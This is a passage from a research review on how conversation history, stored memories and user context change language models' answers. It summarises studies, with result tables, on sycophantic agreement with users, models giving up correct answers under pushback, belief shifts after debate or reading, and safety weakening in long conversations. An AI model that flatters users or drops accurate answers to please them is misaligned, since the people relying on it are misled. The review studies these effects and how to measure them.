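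Interim scores need the same care. A grader that rates each paragraph of an essay before giving an overall mark has already made judgments, as GPT-4o had after its first guilt rating. Its overall mark may differ from the one it would have given after reading the whole essay without rating the paragraphs.

A tester who has to grade in batches to save money can measure the carryover by having the grader mark a sample of items, each several times in a fresh context and several times within a batch, and comparing the average verdicts. The repeated marks show how much of the difference is random variation. Verdicts from the same batch share a history, so the tester shouldn't treat them as independent when calculating the uncertainty. Armstrong's result with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a reason to repeat the check whenever the grader's system prompt changes, even if the model stays the same.

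## Honesty: agreement with a user the model has got to know

A grader's earlier verdicts can shift its next one even when nobody has told it which verdict they want. In an ordinary conversation, the user's messages also reveal their opinions, their habits and the answer they hope for. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Researchers have mostly tested for it in short exchanges where the user states an opinion or disputes an answer. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophancy increases when the model has two weeks of a user's real conversation in its context.

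### Two weeks with 38 students

The participants, 38 students at US colleges, asked a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask one. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries and 34,416 tokens. Jain and colleagues then placed these conversations before new test questions.

Their first measure is *agreement sycophancy*, which means overly agreeable or flattering replies that mirror the user's positive self-image. They chose ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all ten posters to be in the wrong. They used ChatGPT to shorten the posts into questions that any student might ask. In one, the user and a friend are stuck at an airport for 17 hours, and the user goes to a hotel while the friend, who has no visa, has to stay. An answer counts as sycophantic if it does not suggest that the user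 did anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Five models from 2025 answered each question without context and with three kinds of context: the student's conversation, a *memory profile* that summarized this conversation in at most 20 sentences, and a synthetic conversation as long as the student's. The researchers assembled the synthetic conversation from chatbot exchanges that contained nothing about the student. The table gives the rate of sycophantic answers without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context ("ns" means not statistically significant).

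| Model | No context | Synthetic conversation | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 (ns) | +2.1 (ns) | +32.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9 (ns) | +2.8 (ns) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3 (ns) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |

The paper's abstract gives Gemini's rise with a memory profile as "+45%", meaning 45 percentage points. Each answer scores 0 or 1 and the regression coefficient is 0.450, so the rate rises from 30% to about 75%. A 45% relative increase would take it only to 43.5%. Strictly, the coefficient applies to students who were neither men nor liberals, because the regression has separate terms for those groups. Weighting the terms by the makeup of the sample gives an average rise of about 42 points.

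### Knowing the user, or just having a long context

A long context was enough to produce nearly all of the increase in Gemini's agreement with the students. A synthetic conversation that revealed nothing about them raised the rate by 9.2 points, and their own conversations raised it by about 10 on average, after the same weighting. Without the synthetic conversations, a reader would naturally conclude that Gemini agreed more because it had information about the students.

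The synthetic conversations are a useful comparison even when the students' conversations seem to change nothing. With GPT-5.1, the students' conversations made no significant difference compared with no context, but synthetic conversations of the same length lowered the rate by 8.8 points. Something in the real conversations therefore seems to have offset the effect of length. It may not have been information about the user, because the two kinds of conversation also differed in topic and style. Another student's real conversation would have been a closer control.

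The results for Llama 4 Scout are less reliable. With some contexts it produced gibberish, and Jain and colleagues excluded 55% of its synthetic conversations and 38% of its real ones.

A different problem with the memory profile is that it came with an instruction to answer based on the user's personality, which the other conditions lacked. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the context. In the two models they checked, agreement was not significantly related to how accurately the model could describe the user's personality.

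Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular fictional user, and gave them to 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7.0 points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). As a more direct control, they used a different user's profile, which made little difference. Adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.5 points.

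So the profile's content mattered, and length alone did not increase agreement. But a conversation with personal content raised agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points even when it came from a different fictional user. Social conversation may therefore have an effect apart from what it reveals about the person asking. The profile's position also mattered. With 32,000 tokens of science and coding questions between the profile and the message, agreement was only 2.4 points above the baseline.

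Jain and colleagues also measured *perspective sycophancy*, in which answers excessively reflect the user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each suggested government policies on ten political topics, with and without the student's conversation. The students rated how closely each answer matched their own politics, on a four-point scale. Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average. But ratings were higher when the model could describe the student's politics more accurately, rising by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini with each step on a five-step accuracy scale.

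Students gave the two answers different ratings 48% of the time, but some of these differences may be ordinary variation between attempts, since the prompt asked for only one policy per topic.

### Memory that carries over to a new chat

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading assistants usually insert stored memories as text at the start of each session. So opening a new chat removes the old transcript, but the model may still see memories the software extracted from it.

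*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of a conversation's full transcript with those of notes extracted from it. Its benchmark, MIST, has 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, one model plays a user with a mistaken belief and another plays an assistant that politely corrects it. For example, the user might insist that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, when it pairs with thymine. After each side has sent up to four messages, the model being tested gets the question either with the whole conversation or in a new session with notes from one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep).

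The score uses only questions that the model answered correctly with no history. It is the share of these where the model switched to the user's wrong answer. The table gives the March 2026 results for the moral questions.

| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
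| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The paper's abstract describes the increase as up to 40%, but Kimi's rate rose by 54 percentage points with Mem0. Ordinary variation between attempts explains little of the increase, since GPT-5.2 switched to the wrong answer only 1.0% of the time when it answered the moral questions again with no history.

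The effect on the science and medical questions was much smaller. Memory raised the rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and memory system, but the highest rate was 14.4%.

A few lines of notes had more influence than the whole conversation because they left out the corrections. On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of 47 tokens, mainly from what the user had said. Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the original assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or firmly challenged it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user admitted the mistake.

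The way the software presents the notes also affects the rate. With a minimal prompt, replacing the conversation with extracted memories raised the average rate on the moral questions from 12.6% to 27.7%. Keeping the conversation but presenting it as a set of memories raised the rate to 21.4%.

Memory does not have to cause this. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. On a separate test of recalling facts from long conversations, the model did slightly better with the summaries than with Mem0.

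These conversations were short and artificial, and each was about the question that followed. A real user's stored beliefs will often be irrelevant to the next question. The results therefore show how strongly a relevant memory can influence an answer, but not how often that happens in real use.

### What a changed answer can mean

In another common test, the user pushes back on the model's answers, and the *flip rate* is how often the model changes them. A high flip rate may mean the model gives in to pressure, but it may also mean the model was unsure from the start or noticed a real mistake. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) used about 760,000 short replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to separate these possibilities.

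Each replay contains a question, the model's earlier answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. A matched control leaves out the user's line and keeps everything else. If a model changes its answer 30% of the time with the line and 10% of the time without it, the effect of the line is 20 percentage points. Both versions include the earlier answer, so its effect on the next answer largely cancels out.

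**Pressure.** The main test used 240 short moral stories in which the narrator's action was either wrong or acceptable. The user either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the model's answer without giving an opinion. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Model | User fairly confident of the opposite view | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
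| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Of these four models, GPT-5 Mini would rank as the most sycophantic in a test that used only stated opinions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would in one that used only questions. Across ten models, the average correlation between rankings from the two kinds of pushback was −0.01. Rankings from different wordings of the same kind agreed much better, with correlations of 0.82 for opinions and 0.88 for questions. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers in response to either line in the table, even on stories where it was uncertain.

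Huang and Zhang measured each model's initial uncertainty by having it judge every story 21 times before any pushback. The effect of a stated opinion was about 40 points larger for stories on which at least 4 of the 21 answers disagreed with the rest than for stories on which all 21 agreed. A stated opinion made Claude Sonnet 5 change its answer 92 points more often on the ten stories it was least sure about, and 25.5 points more often overall.

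Certainty reduced the effect of opinions but did not eliminate it. On stories where all 21 of Sonnet 5's answers had agreed, the effect was still 17.5 points. Most stories were of this kind, so they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. Because the effect depends partly on certainty, two equally susceptible models could have different flip rates if more of the stories are difficult for one of them.

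**Wording and answer order.** A model may also lean towards a particular word. Suppose a model first called an action acceptable, pressure really changes its judgment 30% of the time, and it also leans towards "no" by 10 percentage points. It then appears to change its mind 20% of the time when asked "Was the action wrong?" and 40% of the time when asked "Was the action acceptable?" The average of the two is the true rate, 30%.

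Huang and Zhang used both phrasings, each with the answer options in both orders, and averaged all four versions. They measured the leaning as

β = P("yes" to "wrong?") + P("yes" to "acceptable?") − 1

β is zero for a model that says yes to exactly one of the two questions. Without pushback, β was never more than 6.6 points from zero on the moral stories. Under pressure, β moved significantly towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and user message, and towards "yes" in nine. The largest shift was 26.4 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test with only one phrasing would count part of these shifts as a change of judgment.

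The order-balanced results also make the two kinds of pressure look more alike. With yes-or-no answers, the correlation between the rankings from opinions and from challenges rose from −0.01 to 0.65. It was only 0.34 when Huang and Zhang used just the phrasing in which a changed judgment is a "yes", where a leaning towards "no" cannot inflate the results. When models chose between lettered options, the correlation was 0.47, which could be chance with ten models. Averaging the two phrasings works only if the leaning affects both equally, and it fails when either is already at 0% or 100%.

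Six of the models also did arithmetic problems with known answers. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points after the user stated an opinion and 65 after a mild challenge. It usually worked through the problem again, showing its calculations in 70% to 91% of replies under most of the polite wordings, compared with 15% without pushback. At least 84% of the replies with calculations sided with the correct answer.

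Claude Haiku 4.5 also changed many answers, but after the user stated an opinion, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Most of these changes came in replies with no visible calculation. A single flip rate would be high for both models, even though pushback made one more accurate and the other less accurate.

The effect of a user's message can also depend on the length of the conversation. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested medical questions in which some users cited invented sources. In single-message tests, citing several false sources raised the rate of sycophancy from 2.0% to 3.1%. Over several turns, it lowered the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%, so a tester who used only single messages would be wrong about the direction of the effect in longer conversations.

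### When adapting to the user is right

An answer can change with the user and still be honest. A vegetarian who asks for a recipe may want the model to remember their diet, and a doctor would explain the same diagnosis differently to a nurse and to a frightened teenager. Personal details can also change which answer is right. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, the user wants a friend's guests to leave when the user gets home from work. A user whose history describes an exhausting job may have a stronger case than one the model knows nothing about.

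Jain and colleagues' agreement measure can't distinguish this kind of adaptation from flattery, because it counts every answer that finds no fault with the user and its only standard is a Reddit verdict on a longer version of the story. The perspective ratings are even less able to distinguish the two, because a policy suggestion that a conservative likes may be just as accurate as one that a liberal likes. Huang and Zhang's study has a similar limit. They treat neither verdict on their moral stories as the truth, and an unsure model may reasonably give some weight to another opinion.

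Questions whose answers don't depend on who asks are a clearer test. For example, adenine pairs with thymine in DNA whatever the user believes. MIST's science questions and Huang and Zhang's arithmetic are of this kind, so both can reveal a loss of accuracy. Even accurate and relevant memories can cause such a loss. In *Memadapter* (2026), adding them lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been correct without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these followed the memory. Because the memories were already accurate, checking them for accuracy would not have prevented these errors.

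Tests that use only questions with a single right answer leave out most advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues try to cover more by labelling each of the user's claims as, for example, valid, false, contested or a matter of values. Their grader counts agreement as a failure only when the claim calls for correction, and it matched human judgments on about 92% of examples. This distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement, but its accuracy depends on the labels, and people will disagree about some of them.

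Tests also need questions on which the model should use what it remembers about the user, since otherwise a model could get a perfect score by ignoring its memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore includes some tasks in which the model should follow a memory and others in which it should not. Pulipaka and colleagues use 200 questions on which the user's stored beliefs should not affect the answer and 100 on which the model needs a memory to answer well. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate on the first kind, at 59%, but failed 23% of the second. Gemini 3 Pro failed all of the first kind and only 4% of the second.

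Across 18 models, the median failure rate on the first kind was about 97%. This isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any of three replies was bad. If every question were equally hard, a 97% failure rate under this rule would mean that about 69% of individual replies were bad.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried a simple fix, which was to give the model only memories that closely resembled the question. With the strictest filter, the failure rate for sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but on the benchmark's questions where a memory would help, the rate of failing to use it rose from 20% to 97%.

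### Lying and concealed uncertainty

A model lies only if it states something that conflicts with its own best answer at that moment, so a model that gives a user's wrong answer is not necessarily lying. MIST shows that a model gave the right answer without the memory, but the memory may have changed its best answer as well as what it told the user.

Few tests seem to measure lying or concealed uncertainty directly while varying the history. *LH-Deception* (2025) simulates a long series of work tasks, then has a separate model review the whole record for deception. Each task depends on the results of earlier ones, so a tester could not measure the effect of the history simply by giving the last task in a fresh context.

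Studies of confidence come closer to isolating the effect of conversation history, although they measure whether a model's confidence is justified, not whether it hides its doubts. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), models became more overconfident after a persuasive message from the user, and changed correct answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), three models answered 150 questions once, over several turns that built on their own answers, and in independent repetitions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell slightly when it built on its own answers. All three models showed almost no change on factual questions.

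A more direct test could continue two copies of the same conversation history. In one, the user asks the question. In the other, the user asks what an impartial expert would answer. If the model gives the expert's answer correctly but tells the user something else, it could still produce the expert's answer after that history. The tester could then repeat both questions after an unrelated conversation of the same length, to see whether the two answers differ because of the user's history or would differ after any long conversation.

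## Values questionnaires, stated beliefs and long conversations

Questions about a model's personality or political views have no right answer, so testers can't check whether a user's opinion has led the model to a wrong one, as they can with factual questions. Researchers often look for consistency instead, because a model with a stable trait should answer the same questionnaire in much the same way each time. But if the model's earlier answers are in the conversation, it may simply continue their pattern.

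### Personality questions with and without the earlier answers

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, a 120-item personality questionnaire. Each item is a statement about the model, such as "You worry about things", and the model picks one of five options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". Each answer scores 1 to 5 towards one of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and a trait's score is the average over its items. The models answered the items both in separate, fresh contexts and in a single conversation that kept every earlier item and answer.

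To measure consistency, the researchers ran the questionnaire three times, varying a detail that should not matter, such as the wording of the options. They calculated the percentage of items that got the same score in all three runs. Keeping the history raised this percentage in 26 of the 35 combinations of model and detail, and lowered it in eight. The table gives some of the largest changes in each direction.

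| Model | What varied between runs | Fresh context | History kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instructions | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Wording of the options | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Order of the options | 45.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Wording of the options | 61.7% | 36.7% |

Each of the four models tested also gave some items a different score when its earlier answers were kept in context. The trait profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo changed most. A tester could therefore get a fairly repeatable profile with the history and a different one without it.

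Both results make sense if the earlier answers work as examples for the later ones. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo only its most recent answers, including more of them brought its responses closer to those it gave with the full history. A few early answers can therefore influence all the rest, and two runs with similar early answers will tend to stay similar. So 120 matching answers from one conversation are much weaker evidence of a trait than 120 from separate conversations.

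In one test, researchers rewrote the conversation history so that every earlier answer was the middle option, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate". The models had previously chosen this option for only two or three of the 120 items. With the rewritten history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for all of them. The Gemini and Llama answers were perfectly consistent, but they matched a pattern that the researchers had invented.

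Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the two GPT models still relied partly on an intrinsic personality, because they did not always copy the middle option. This is weak evidence of personality, since a general preference for certain options would have the same effect. The GPT models also copied the invented answers less than Gemini and Llama did, but their scores changed more when the history contained their own answers. How readily a model copies invented answers therefore may not predict how much its own earlier answers will change its scores.

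Question order also affected some models' profiles. The researchers put the items in random order, grouped them by trait, or rotated through the five traits. The GPT profiles stayed about the same, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait, where the most recent examples are usually answers about the same trait.

Whether a model looks more consistent can also depend on the measure of consistency. When the history was kept, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer across runs more often for four of the five details that the researchers varied. But its trait profiles became less consistent for all five by the researchers' own measure of agreement between profiles.

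The best check in the study compares consistency with an outside standard, human annotators' existing personality ratings of 32 fictional characters from *Harry Potter* and other works. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo took a shorter questionnaire while playing these characters.

| | Same answer in all three runs | Match with human ratings | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.6% | 67.4 | 8.2 |
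| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fresh contexts | 34.8% | 67.9 | 6.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, history kept | 51.0% | 68.7 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, fresh contexts | 34.6% | 68.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, history kept | 48.1% | 68.9 | 6.4 |

With the history, the models repeated their answers far more often, but their portrayals were only slightly more accurate. Random answers score 67.4 on the researchers' measure of how well the profiles match, and the best result was only 1.5 points higher.

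### Near-certain answers and the spread of opinion

In a human survey, answers vary because people hold different opinions. A model's answers to a single input vary only because the software picks each word at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. Kang tried to use these probabilities in place of survey percentages to test whether a model satisfies the QQ equality. In human surveys, the equality holds when the share of people who give different answers to two questions is the same in either order. Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small open model in which Armstrong found that a new system prompt could reverse the effect of an earlier answer. The test used 18 pairs of questions: ten from past surveys, three with the names changed, and five new ones.

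The test needs the probability of every pair of answers. Kang first asked question A and recorded the probability of each answer. Kang then inserted a "yes" as the model's reply, asked question B and recorded the probabilities again, and did the same with a "no". If the model answers yes to A with probability 0.7, and no to B with probability 0.2 after that yes, the probability of a yes followed by a no is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Kang repeated the procedure with B first. Inserting both replies let Kang measure what follows an answer that the model would almost never give by itself.

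Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the equality by more than the 0.02 that Kang allowed. But Kang warns against concluding much from this, because 17 of the pairs were *saturated*, meaning that the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. At a threshold of 95% instead of 99%, all 18 pairs were saturated.

The equality tests little when a model's answers are saturated. If a model is completely certain of every answer, its two answers either always differ or never differ in a given order. The difference between the two orders can then only be −1, 0 or 1, and the pair passes only if it is 0. For one pair from a 1979 survey, the difference was −0.01 when the model answered directly and −1.00 when the prompt told it to answer as a survey respondent. Seven of the eight pairs that Kang tested with the respondent prompt were still saturated.

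The labels on the answers also mattered. For 13 pairs, the model had to reply with the letter A or B, and Kang ran each pair twice, swapping the letters the second time. For one pair from a 1997 survey, the difference between orders was −0.56 with one assignment of letters and +0.92 with the other, averaging 0.18. In Gallup's poll on Clinton and Gore that year, the difference was 0.004 in size. Four of the 13 pairs passed with one assignment and failed with the other.

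Another pair shows how misleading the averages can be. In one order, the model answered yes to both questions with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61. In the other order, it answered no to both with near certainty. The pair passed because the two answers always matched within each order, even though the probability of a yes changed by 39 percentage points between orders. Kang's figures imply that the 39% is the average of about 68% with one assignment of letters and 9% with the other. Unlike a survey result, it isn't the share of people who agreed, and it doesn't describe the model's answers to either version of the question.

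Even without saturation or label effects, a model's answer probabilities would not measure the spread of opinion in a population. If a model answers yes 60% of the time, a tester who samples 1,000 replies will get about 600 yeses, but all of them come from one system given one input. They do not show that 60% of any population agrees, or that the model would answer the same way if the tester reworded the question. Kang suggests combining different personas or models to create variation more like a population's. The result would then depend on which ones the tester included and how much weight each received.

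Kang tested only one small model, with its reasoning mode off, and does not claim that others behave the same way. Armstrong found that instruction-tuned models often answered with at least 99% confidence, which suggests that the problem is not unique to the model Kang tested.

### A housing survey in two orders

Researchers who want models to stand in for a population often combine personas. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open-weight models with 843 Americans who had taken part in a survey experiment. The participants rated their support for an affordable-housing project from 1 to 4, once for a project an eighth of a mile from their home and once for a project two miles away. About half rated the near project first. Each model answered the same questions 720 times, with a prompt that assigned it a political party and made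 it either a renter or a homeowner.

The main measure was how much more homeowners' support fell than renters' when the project was nearby. The difference was −0.285 points in people and −0.242 in Qwen 2.5 14B, the closest of the eight models. But Qwen's estimate was 0.367 higher when the near project came first than when it came second. Since the two orders were equally common, the estimate must have been about −0.06 with the near project first and −0.43 with it second, both further from the human figure than their average was.

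Question order also significantly changed this estimate in Llama 3.1 8B (by 0.367), Mistral 7B (by 0.163) and Gemma 3 12B (by 0.100). In people, the change was 0.036 and not significant. Cai and colleagues warn against concluding that the models were more sensitive to question order than people, because they tested each source separately and never compared the models' order effects directly with the human one.

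The 95% interval for the human change, from −0.169 to 0.235, includes changes as large as those in Mistral and Gemma, though not those in Qwen and Llama. The models' answers also vary much less than the human ones, so a small effect of question order is more likely to be statistically significant in the models. Within a typical group, such as Republican renters rating the near project, Qwen's answers had about a tenth of the variance of the human ones. In at least half of the groups, Gemma's answers had no variance at all.

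Two other changes to what came before an answer affected the results. Adding the original survey's opening questions and a short true-or-false quiz about housing changed Qwen's overall response to distance by 0.289 points but had no clear effect on the difference between owners and renters. When three models were asked to explain each choice before making it, between 21% and 35% of their choices differed from those they made without explaining. When the explanation came after the choice, only 4% of Qwen's choices and 1% of Gemma's differed, so ordinary variation accounts for little of the change in those two models. For Phi-4 14B, 30% differed when it explained first and 21% when it explained afterwards, so much of its apparent change could be ordinary variation.

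### Stated beliefs after debate, persuasion and reading

In the experiments described so far, the history was mostly other survey questions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used activities that might come up in ordinary work in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They recorded a model's answer to a question, had the model do an activity, then asked the question again with the activity in context. "Belief" here means only what the model answers, or the view its action seems to imply.

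In the debates, two models took opposite sides for ten rounds. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had accepted and another had refused on safety grounds. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to change the other's mind with a particular technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. In the reading condition, a model received up to 80,000 words from a book or document with a conservative or progressive outlook, summarised it, and answered 51 political questions. In the research condition, it searched the web for material about the same works.

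The table shows how often each model changed its stated belief, followed by how often it changed its action. The persuasion figures are for the technique of presenting facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
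| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |

GPT-5 was the most easily persuaded, changing its stated belief in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the technique. When it instead rated its agreement from 0 to 100, its rating moved an average of 29 points towards the other side after a debate, compared with 19 for Claude. GPT-5's changes in stated belief were therefore not just small movements across the midpoint between two options.

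The researchers chose questions on which models disagreed, so these rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for ordinary questions. They also gave GPT-5 and Claude one set of dilemmas and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS another, so differences between the two pairs could come from the models, the questions or both. Changing an answer after hearing a good argument isn't necessarily a fault. Because the researchers designed the dilemmas to have no obviously correct answer, the results don't show which changes of mind were reasonable.

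Reading had a smaller but more surprising effect, since nobody was trying to persuade the model. All the models' stated beliefs moved towards the politics of the text they read. Conservative texts had the larger effect, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and had more room to move in the conservative direction. The shift from conservative texts also generally grew as the model read more, while the shift from progressive texts usually appeared early or not at all.

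The main results don't subtract the changes that would occur if a model answered the same question again. But answers moved to the right after conservative texts and to the left after progressive ones, which is evidence that the text had a real effect. Random variation or context length alone would not produce that pattern.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the shifts came from passages about each topic. They blanked out the sentences most closely related to the topic and repeated the test on ten topics. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its stated belief in 90% of cases, and the rate was still 90% with the 200 most closely related sentences blanked out. The researchers attribute the shifts to the general framing of the text. But they selected sentences by similarity in meaning, which may have missed passages that relate to a topic indirectly.

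#### Whether words and actions move together

Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that changes in action align with changes in stated belief, but in their results they call the match partial. The table supports the description in the results. After debates, GPT-5 changed its stated belief more than twice as often as Claude, yet both models changed their actions about equally often. After web research, GPT-5 almost never changed its stated belief but changed its action 10% of the time.

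Over ten rounds of persuasion, most of the change in GPT-5's and Claude's stated beliefs came early, while their actions kept changing throughout. A tester who stopped after two rounds could therefore underestimate how much a model's actions would eventually change.

After debates, Claude changed about 25% of its stated beliefs and 40% of its actions. Even if these rates were similar, they would not show that stated beliefs and actions change together. The actions could have changed on every question where the stated belief changed, or on none of them. A tester would have to report how often both changed on the same question, and whether they changed in the same direction.

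How well the actions measure beliefs is also debatable. In one political task, the model works at a border checkpoint and can use software tools to list applicants, inspect their documents, and approve or deny entry. One model denied entry to an applicant without the necessary documents, and GPT-5-mini, which judged the actions, counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. An official who wanted looser controls might have made the same decision because the existing rules required it.

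For the moral dilemmas, the example of an "action" is the model's answer when asked what it would do as a city official, which is closer to a second statement of belief than to an action. The official can allow a street performance, scale it down or halt it, but the judge has to assign the answer to one of two sides. If the model changes only the conditions attached to its decision, the judge could therefore count that as a reversal or as no change.

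### Conduct in long conversations

A change in a questionnaire score or a stated opinion may not harm the user. It would be more serious if a model became less careful, or stopped following its instructions, as an ordinary conversation went on. Researchers call a model's gradual movement away from its assigned role *persona drift*. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that a 2024 study led by Li (not the Li and colleagues who replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged") found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself.

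One proposed explanation is that the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows, so it has less influence on each reply. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites newer work by Robinette and colleagues in which several kinds of model followed instructions less reliably in longer conversations.

The subject of a conversation may matter more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a direction in the internal states of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) that indicates how close a model is to its usual assistant persona. Another model played the user. All three models moved away from the assistant persona in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the philosophy of AI. Llama was most stable in conversations about writing, so the number of turns alone can't explain its drift.

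This measures a model's internal state, and a shift in it does not necessarily mean that the reply is harmful. A model may move away from its usual persona when it adopts a novelist's voice at the user's request, and the researchers suggest that this is why Gemma drifted somewhat in writing tasks.

In August 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. The company was responding to questions about a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old user.

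OpenAI has since reported that, in tests simulating high-risk situations, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The company doesn't say clearly whether these are relative changes or percentage points, and without the starting rates a reader can't work out how often the model still fails.

A small study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, tested two ways to prevent problems of this kind. Liu, Zheng and colleagues created nine fictional users and gave each one three 12-turn conversations. In one conversation, the model received periodic prompts to stay grounded. In another it received a single safety instruction, and in the third there was no intervention. Two OpenAI models scored each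 whole conversation from −1 to 4 for how far the replies endorsed the user's unsupported beliefs.

The periodic prompts lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). They did no better than the single instruction (difference 0.03 points, interval −0.20 to 0.18). If the instruction had lost most of its effect within 12 turns, the repeated prompts should have had a clearer advantage. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that the effect does not fade rapidly over 12 turns, although nine fictional users are too few to be conclusive.

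The pilot cannot show whether safety declines as a conversation gets longer, because Liu and colleagues compared interventions in conversations of the same length and gave each conversation one overall score. To measure a decline, they would have needed to put the same test message after short and long histories, or at least score each turn separately. They removed the interventions from the transcripts before scoring, but a simple classifier could still identify the condition from the model's replies 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The judges may have noticed the same differences in style.

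Models under sustained hostile pressure tend to give fewer safe replies as a conversation continues, but *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) does not attribute the whole decline to the accumulated history.

Single-message and multi-turn tests can also give different impressions of a new model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests.

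#### When the history should change what a model does

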